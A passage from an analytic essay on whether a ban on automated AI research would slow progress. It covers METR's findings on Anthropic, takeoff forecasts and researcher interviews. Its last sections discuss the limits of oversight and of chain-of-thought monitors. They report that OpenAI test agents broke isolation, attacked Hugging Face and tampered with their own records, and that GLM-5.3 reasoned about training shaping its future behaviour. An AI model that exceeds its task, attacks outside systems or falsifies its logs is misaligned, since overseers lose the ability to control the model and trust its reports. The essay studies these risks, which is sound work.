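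The forecast concerns a company's whole stock of chips, so training runs could continue to grow fivefold a year for another year or two if the company moved chips from other work to training. Determined companies can also build faster, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it finished its Colossus data center in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. Epoch AI still expects the delays to slow AI progress, partly because researchers would have less compute for experiments.

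Slower growth in chips would make a ban more effective. If training compute grew twofold a year instead of 3.75-fold, and algorithms still improved threefold, human-led research would need 3.9 years for a thousandfold gain instead of 2.9. Automated research would lose much less. With software progress eight times as fast, the middle value in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the same gain would take between eight and nine months in either case. (This leaves out the compute bottleneck and the dependence of algorithms on scale, both of which would hurt automated research.)

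### Anthropic's pace in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of what happens once AI joins the research. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free.

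METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier pace. Well-specified tasks have clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This is either because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to tests than its rivals do.

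The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest class of model, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Adding the unreleased models rules that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. A one-time jump is much less alarming than a lasting change of pace, and it is hard to distinguish a mixture of the two from a steady acceleration using a single year of scores.

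METR had better evidence than this, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Outsiders still have to take much on trust, but the redactions don't imply that the missing evidence is decisive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

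Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. One leading indicator in that version implied 1.97.

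The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected, not the progress it had observed.

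### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had mattered more in late 2025. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that the public version gives no decisive evidence of the cause.

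Anthropic's chief science officer also plays down training compute, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. If those estimates have become more exaggerated over time, methods like that of Ho and colleagues have attributed some algorithmic progress to compute.

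Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the same measure for OpenAI in November. Loss fell over time at both companies. Pretraining loss can't show the whole acceleration because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as coding and science problems.

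Doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than twice the research labor. Suppose software and chips each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute. If the contribution from chips stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast to double total growth. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Research also needs experiments, and if labor and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of software progress rises only with the square root of labor, so the company would need four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also get harder to find over a year of faster progress, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

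Cotra uses this to mean roughly that every researcher experiences ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close. But the calculation assumes that AI caused the whole doubling, and if the true acceleration is 1.4-fold, the result is much smaller.

### The companies' accounts of their own work

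Most of what AI companies publish describes how much they use AI, and estimating the effect on progress from this requires several assumptions. For example, Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code output. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that total output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, if each line were as useful as before, coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and coding could partly replace other work.

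That assumption could easily fail. Suppose instead that every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought. If writing code took no time, a researcher could then finish at most twice as much work, and would need only twice as much code. If researchers wrote eight times as much, most of the extra code would add little. For example, a company might use it to test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

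Employee surveys have other problems. In May, METR (2026) judged that one Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and people's poor ability to estimate how much AI speeds them up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to a later report of fourfold productivity by asking what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

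OpenAI's account also mostly describes how much it uses AI. Its coding agents' share of research compute rose a hundredfold, but that need not mean the company was learning a hundred times as much. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, how much of the research AI performs, and how well people oversee its actions. These figures would help a regulator judge whether people or AI are doing the research, but they would not by themselves show how much slower it would go without AI.

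### Whether AI was choosing the experiments

It matters for a ban whether AI caused the acceleration by choosing experiments or by writing code for people who chose them. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal provides some evidence, because it tests research taste separately from coding.

The models' compute advantage has doubled every three months only since December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Before that, each doubling took fourteen months, and the models started far behind. On four of the problems, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 0.14, meaning it needed about seven times as much compute as the best human expert to do equally well. Anthropic's progress had already begun to accelerate by then. Models that used compute so inefficiently in experiments are unlikely to have sped up progress by choosing better experiments, so the early acceleration probably came from AI's help with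 coding and from causes other than AI.

By the autumn of 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken the experts, and its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. Companies that let such a model choose their experiments may now benefit in a way they could not have a year earlier.

The models still show signs of weakness. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the research literature in 540 of the models' final submissions, or in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts invented nothing either, so forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The best experts measured the random variation between runs at the start, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

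Real research rarely comes with a clear score, so Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring rule on four problems. This roughly halved the models' advantage, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

TasteVal does not test another part of taste, choosing which problem to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a version of this in *TASTE* by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' verdict 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another human researcher. The test measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about which research will succeed, but the result suggests that people were contributing judgment that AI could not yet supply.

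### Why before and after are hard to compare

METR's comparison of progress before and after AI joined the research is an obvious way to measure the feedback loop, but it omits whatever AI contributed in the earlier period. Programmers were already using coding assistants in 2024, so it compares a great deal of AI help with a smaller amount.

Progress also speeds up for other reasons. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in their data and found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, almost the same factor as at Anthropic two years later. They linked the faster progress of that period to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis of four measures of capability, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three and also attributed it to reasoning models. People invented that technique, so much of the 2024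 acceleration did not come from the feedback loop.

The method can also detect an acceleration that didn't happen. When Ho and colleagues tested theirs on artificial data with perfectly steady progress, it did so 38% of the time. Better tests may not come soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

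Experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI could measure its effect better than historical comparisons can. METR has tried this with software developers, but by February 2026 many would no longer take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too small. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took.

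Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure how much AI helps today, not whether that help feeds back into better AI. If Anthropic's tools had made its researchers permanently twice as productive and then stopped improving, the before-and-after figures for the first year could look much the same as if each model were speeding up work on the next. Researchers would need to follow several generations of models to see whether each one's contribution made the next one's larger. A year is too short for much of this to show, because it takes time for people to do research with a new model and then release its successor.

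### What a ban would take away now

The figures give a rough upper limit on how much a ban would slow Anthropic today. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing all of AI's help would reduce it to about 1.2 times the earlier pace. With the lower estimate of 1.4, it would fall to about 1.1 times. This would be a large cut, between about a quarter and two fifths, but AI was already improving very quickly at the earlier pace.

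A ban alone would remove less than this, because people could keep using AI as a tool. When the acceleration began, people were choosing most of the experiments and AI was writing much of the code. Anthropic could argue that even the quarter or so of its model research that Claude leads counts as human-led, because people supervise it. If the ban defined automated research narrowly, it might hardly slow research at first. It would mainly stop companies from giving AI the tasks it has only just begun to do better than people.

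The old pace would not continue by itself either. In Jones's equation, human-led progress slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing, and companies have also relied on rapid growth in chips. A supporter of the ban could reasonably expect human-led research to be slower in 2030 than it was in 2024. A critic could reply that the researchers of 2030 would have far better tools. We can't tell from the record which effect would be larger, because people have never had tools this good while still having to make every important choice themselves.

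## Forecasts with and without the feedback loop

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which a fictional company automates its own research and builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027. One of the forecasts behind the story, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), is directly relevant to a ban. It estimates how long people would take to get from AI that automates coding to superintelligence without AI's help, and then how much AI's help would shorten that time.

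They divided the work into three steps, starting from a superhuman coder. This system codes as well as a company's best engineer but 30 times as fast, and runs cheaply enough for the company to have 30 copies for each human researcher. The first step is to a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all AI research, including choosing experiments. The second is to a superintelligent AI researcher, which is better still, by twice the gap between a company's median researcher and its best one. The third is to superintelligence, which requires a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task and is close to the usual definition of the term.

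| Step | People alone: median (80% range) | With AI's help: median |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), but a 15% chance of no wait at all | About 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | About 2 months |

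With AI's help, the median time to complete all the steps is about a year. People working alone seem to need more than a century, but adding the medians for individual steps doesn't give the median total. Most of the distributions have long upper tails, so one slow step can delay everything. With AI's help, for example, the rounded medians add up to ten months, but the simulation's median total is 13 months.

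The four-year estimate for the first step is a judgment about what the first superhuman coder might still lack. It could already be a superhuman researcher. If not, people might only have to build new training exercises, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought would take one to four years. They might instead have to make training much more efficient or solve a scientific problem such as learning from fewer examples, either of which could take two to fifteen years.

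The 19 years come from two more judgments. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people would need about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, to build AI as good as a company's median researcher, and five more to match the best one. Those five years multiply the total stock of research by 1.5. They judged the next step to be twice as large on their scale of skill, so the stock has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years' worth to about 34, which takes 19 years. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, the 19 years would become 60. They guessed that the last step was one and a half times as large as the one before it, which gives about 80 years. The median rises to 95 once the simulation includes the uncertainty.

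Three outside forecasters estimated that the second step would take 11.5 years, with a range of about 2 to 27, so they thought a wait of centuries was much less likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland also thought the top of their own range for the last step was too high.

The estimates of how much AI would speed up software progress are no firmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected progress to be 5 times as fast with a superhuman coder as with people alone, 25 times with a superhuman researcher, 250 times with a superintelligent researcher and 2,000 times with a superintelligence. They tried three methods for the figure of 25. Two relied on small surveys of AI researchers and gave 26 and 24. The third multiplied guesses about separate benefits and gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. In December 2025 they added a warning that the whole forecast relies substantially on intuition, and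 the project has since replaced the model.

### Adjusting the estimates for a ban alone

The estimates for people alone assume much stricter limits than a ban on automated AI research would impose. Kokotajlo and Lifland held the supply of chips, the size of training runs and the number of researchers fixed to isolate progress in software. With only a ban in place, all three could grow.

A rough correction for chips assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows fourfold, close to the rates before AI contributed much. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year instead of threefold, so people make the same gain in log 3 / log 12, or 44%, of the time. This shortens 19 years to about eight, and four years to less than two.

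This does not work for the 95-year figure. Tripling algorithmic efficiency every year for that long would multiply it by about 10^45, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that software can improve by a factor of only about 10^13. Even the eight-year figure assumes enormous spending. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, a company must multiply its training budget by about 2.7 every year to get fourfold growth in computing power. A company that started at $1 billion would be spending nearly $4 trillion by the end of the period.

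Algorithms wouldn't keep improving threefold a year either. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's arithmetic, a team of fixed size has to double its accumulated research for each further gain of the same size, so its progress slows from the first year. If algorithms started at threefold and slowed in this way, 19 years of work by people alone would bring a smaller gain than the simple correction assumes, and growing compute would supply more of that gain. The 19 years would then shrink to about six, or to about eight and a half if compute only doubled each year. The simple correction therefore gives a reasonable answer for this step partly by luck, because two of its errors roughly cancel out.

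The two growth rates also depend on each other, since some algorithms, like the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs. But Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this to hold back an intelligence explosion only slightly, because companies probably measure their algorithms' progress every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time.

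Allowing for AI tools may change the 19-year estimate the most. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's comparison, the human-only researchers could use AI to generate training data or to experiment on, but not to write code. A ban alone would let researchers keep the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland pictured elite human scientists directing large teams of these coders, which would count as human-led research. A fivefold speed-up would cut the 19 years to about four with a fixed stock of chips, or to about three if compute also grew fourfold a year.

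On these numbers, a ban alone would lengthen the second step from four months to between three and eight years, depending mainly on whether companies could keep using their best coding agents. The figures are too uncertain to plan around, but they show that the 19-year estimate may shrink greatly once people have tools and chips.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the older forecast in December. It lets chips and staff grow, and it simulates the path from today's AI to superintelligence with one set of equations. It begins with METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The forecasters extend that trend to the point where an automated coder could replace a company's entire coding staff, and calculate how much effective compute reaching that point would take.

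From then on, research taste matters most. Automated coders can run experiments quickly, but chips limit how many a company can run, so further acceleration depends on learning more from each one. The model estimates how much AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and compares this with how much harder new ideas become to find. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research takes less time than the last, even with no new chips.

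In the older model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone would not sustain an acceleration. But the uncertainty is wide. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, including 17% in which they speed up at least as much as in the older model. Some runs go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration does not last and superintelligence comes only after more chips are available.

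The new model also forecast the superhuman coder about five years later than the old one, in December 2031 instead of January 2027. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The old model had a bug, and it also accidentally assumed that software never gets harder to improve. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did counting experiment compute as an input to research. The project admits that many of the new model's settings are guesses too, and Kokotajlo trusts it less on the speed of the final stages than on the date of automated coding.

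### Stopping the chips instead of the loop

One of the model's authors has run it with Kokotajlo's settings to test what happens if the number of chips stops growing while AI keeps improving AI.

| Growth in compute stops | Automated coder arrives | From there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| At the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| At the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

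The date matters so much because companies keep the chips they already have. By 2029 they would own most of the computing power they needed for automated coding, so losing a year or two of growth would have little effect. If growth stopped in 2027, they would have to make up for many missing years of it with better software, and would have fewer chips for the experiments needed to develop that software.

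The model's assumptions about research explain the rest. Ten times as much experiment compute raises the useful output of research about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times as many human coders would only double or perhaps triple it. Because compute has this larger effect and has also been growing faster than staff, it supplies roughly 70% of the growth in research output before any automation, and people supply the remainder. In the model, no amount of extra coding labor can raise output more than 15-fold.

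This offers critics of a ban some encouragement, because a ban alone would leave both the chips and the people in place. But the runs can't show how much a ban would slow progress. Estimating that would require the opposite run, in which compute keeps growing but AI contributes nothing to research. No published run of that kind has come to light, although anyone can change many of the model's settings on the project's website. Subtracting one existing result from another wouldn't give the answer, because chips and automated researchers make each other more useful, so freezing the chips also removes part of the loop's benefit.

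### A forecast that leaves out the loop

The nearest substitute comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They took Jones's equation and replaced the researchers with experiment compute, E, so that dA/dt is proportional to E^λ A^(1−β). Algorithms then settle at a growth rate of λ/β times that of experiment compute. Task length and compute had both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derived that the length of task AI can complete rises as a power, γ, of effective compute. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate,

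growth rate of task length = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of task length. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off slightly for the largest models. The researchers don't regard two families as decisive.

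They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending plans, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. If compute had kept to its old trend, AI would complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. Requiring success 80% of the time lengthens the delay to seven years, because AI would reach that harder target later and more of the progress toward it would fall in the slow period.

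This forecast assumes no software loop and growing compute, as under a ban. But it can't measure the effect of a ban, because it also assumes that researchers, whether human or AI, make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues assume this partly for simplicity. In an appendix they add human researchers, and the formula stays the same as long as staff and compute grow at similar rates. If they are right, people would build AI that can do a month of software work in about 2029 to 2033, with or without a ban. That AI would still be well short of superintelligence. Their trend also ends in 2025, before the acceleration at Anthropic.

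### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again during 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. By August, his median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

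By then the forecasters had a second method for predicting when an automated coder would arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the result keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up was twofold, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, the number has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates.

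Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Kokotajlo had also given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, which has to be much better than those experts.

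| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight line through recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how automated Anthropic's research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much employees think AI speeds up their work | Mid 2028 |
| Runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

The first three methods assume that AI won't speed up progress any further, and they still give dates in 2027 or 2028. But the trends they extend already include AI's help, so the methods hold the feedback loop at its present strength instead of removing it.

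September 2027 was ten months away when the update appeared. If the recent trend already includes the full 1.7-fold effect, and all of AI's help disappeared, the ten months would become roughly 17 and the date would move to the spring of 2028. A ban alone would cause a shorter delay, perhaps only a few months, since people would keep their tools. A ban would matter much more after this milestone, because it would stop companies from using the superhuman AI researcher for AI research.

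Lifland and colleagues' dates assume no substantial slowdown, so they don't cover that world. They do want companies to pause or slow down, and the project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes an international agreement.

### Doubts about the short forecasts

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding but objects to inferring superintelligence from it. METR measured progress towards automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often agree that this automation is coming, but argue, as Reed does, that AI will then need data from the rest of the economy. METR's assessment contains no evidence on whether AI will need that data. Tadepalli also thinks that growth in experiment compute probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration, and a ban alone would not affect that growth.

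A post by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much the forecast depends on which skills AI acquires. It splits research taste in the November model into two skills. The first is judging whether a small experiment's result will carry over to a large training run, which a company can check. The second is judging whether better scores mean that an AI is really more useful or original, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both at the project's rate, it beats top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If it improves at the second skill a sixth as fast, this happens in February 2029.

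Compute grows by about 180% a year in both cases, so the 20-month difference comes from the quality of AI's judgment. Among published forecasts, this comparison is the closest to a partial ban, under which companies would keep their chips and automate everything except some of the judgment. The match isn't exact, because a ban would leave that judgment to people, who may be better at it than slowly improving AI. The sixfold difference is also an assumption.

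There is less agreement about the trend in task length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, extrapolations from test scores gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google did. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than a hundred times too high for both companies. Real research is messier than a test, and the gap has been widening. These results weaken forecasts that rely on METR's measure. They weaken the newer forecasts less, because those draw on several kinds of evidence, though one kind is employees' opinions of how much AI helps them.

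In February 2026, the project's review of its own record, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid 2029. Before allowing for automation, they expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay these events further.

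This is a respectable record for such a specific scenario, but the estimates for humans working without AI have no comparable record. No frontier company has stopped using AI in its research, so nobody has been able to check whether 19 years was too long or too short. Since 2025, the forecasters have moved their dates for AI-assisted research by years in both directions, and their dates for unassisted research are unlikely to be more reliable.

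### Interviews with AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report a wider range of opinion in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

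The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part: seven found through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They looked for people who would disagree, but researchers who already cared about AI improving itself were probably more likely to accept. One person developed the themes alone, and an AI system, Claude, sorted the participants' positions on several questions. The counts are therefore much more useful for identifying what researchers disagree about than for estimating how many hold each view.

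Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants worried that it would amplify other dangers, and in 17 that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but in 16 interviews participants raised technical doubts that this would lead to explosive growth. Field and colleagues had defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that eventually needs no human intervention. This definition requires less than the acceleration in the growth models, so someone could agree that an explosion is possible without expecting superintelligence within a year.

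Most participants expected AI to become an excellent programmer first, then to handle parts of a research project, and finally to run whole projects. They disagreed about the last stage. Researchers at frontier companies mostly expected steady improvements to lead there, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was recognising the good ones.

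Participants offered several explanations for the split between companies and universities. Company researchers had watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong, and their employers encouraged them to discuss these scenarios. Academics are habitually skeptical, and one who talks about intelligence explosions risks looking like a crank. But believers are also more likely to join the companies, and the companies have investors to impress. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration at Anthropic, so some of the skeptics may since have changed their minds.

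The participants also disagreed about red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One described such rules as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. Some thought enforcement would require intolerable surveillance. Almost all favored more transparency, including mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research. Supporters and opponents of red lines both worried that a limit could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to achieve anything.

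## Whether the automated route is the hardest to control

Even if automated research is the fastest route to superintelligence, showing that it is also the hardest to control requires a separate argument. AI can improve quickly without anyone losing control of it. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours and endangered nobody, because it could only choose chess moves. A company could also spend ten years developing one model and still be unable to tell what goals it had.

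*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) makes that argument in three claims: automated researchers would produce more than people can oversee, their improvements would make further research faster, and automation would speed up capability research more than safety research. Ord lists overlapping dangers in a single paragraph. Like Lermen, Ord expects safety research to fall behind, along with deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Ord adds that one misaligned system could corrupt its successors, each new model could be a bigger jump from the last, and a leading company could pull further ahead of its rivals.

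Some of these dangers come from speed and others from taking people out of the work.

| Danger | If automated research were slow | If human-led research were fast |
|---|---|---|
| More output than people can read | Mostly remains, since it depends on the number of agents | Smaller, though AI-written code can still outrun its reviewers |
| A misaligned system shapes its successors | Remains | Smaller, though AI still writes code and training data |
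| Larger jumps between models | Mostly disappears | Remains |
| Wider gaps between rivals | Mostly disappears | Remains |
| Safety research falls behind | Smaller, since there is more time | Remains |

A ban alone would reduce the last three only as far as it slowed progress.

### More work than people can read

Lermen imagines a company running 10,000 automated researchers that each produce about 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would read roughly 100 million words a day, about one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing power, which has been doubling every seven months, the share the thousand people could read would fall to about one in a million by 2030.

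People may not need to read most of the agents' records, since managers don't read everything their staff write and auditors work from samples. Suppose the agents leave a million records a day and people read 100 of them at random. If 7% of the records contain something forbidden, the readers will almost certainly find an example every day. If only one record does, they have a 0.01% chance of seeing it. Sampling can therefore reveal widespread misbehavior but is nearly useless for catching a single decisive act, such as a hidden change to the next model's training data.

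Readers also have to recognise what they see, which proved difficult after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test, intending each to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how an automated program would score their work. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions, though the investigators saw only small-scale examples, in about 7% of the records they examined.

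The three investigators had six days at OpenAI to analyze about 1,300 extremely long records. They had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", and their automated search missed some of the tampering. This supports Lermen's point about volume, especially since the investigators already knew something had gone wrong.

But the agents were taking a test that people had set up, not doing AI research or building a successor, so a ban on automated AI research would probably not have prevented the incident. It is better evidence about large groups of agents, whatever their work, and a ban alone would let companies run those. The incident is still relevant to automated research because OpenAI has reported that agents also broke into the company's own systems, which was outside METR's investigation, and automated researchers would work inside systems like these.

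The usual answer to the volume problem is to have AI do most of the reading. Monitors that are cheap to run can pass doubtful cases to better ones, which can pass the hardest cases to people. Many monitors rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Lermen warns that models don't always write down the reasoning behind their answers, and that researchers are already developing models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words. An automated researcher told to make AI more efficient might adopt such a design. Human researchers might adopt it too, but then someone would have to decide that the efficiency was worth losing readable reasoning.

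Lermen also expects people to check less once the first few checks find no problems, as they do with other kinds of automation. Human-led research has the same weakness if its engineers accept code from AI tools that usually work.

### A system that shapes its successors

An AI that builds the next AI could pass on its own goals or prevent its makers from correcting them, and its successor could do the same. To do this deliberately, the AI would need to have goals that conflict with its makers' wishes, understand that its work affects later models, know how to change their training to get the result it wants, and get past the company's tests.

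There is some evidence that a model can consider its effect on later models without being prompted to. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe ordinary behavioral tests they reviewed for Apollo Research, a lab that looks for deception in AI. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced in training and so become more likely later, although the tests had not mentioned training or future models.

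GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could reason the same way, behaving well during training so that training wouldn't change those goals. But GLM-5.3 was not doing AI research, and the finding doesn't show that its reasoning changed any later model. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, as the model learned to think about what would earn a reward. If only automated AI research were banned, companies could still train models this way.

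A model can also influence its successors unintentionally. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behavior companies choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. This could preserve good behavior as well as bad, and it could also happen in human-led research, for example when people train a new model on an old one's answers. Automation gives a misaligned system more opportunity to influence its successors on purpose, because fewer people choose the data or look at the code.

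### Whether AI would want to improve itself

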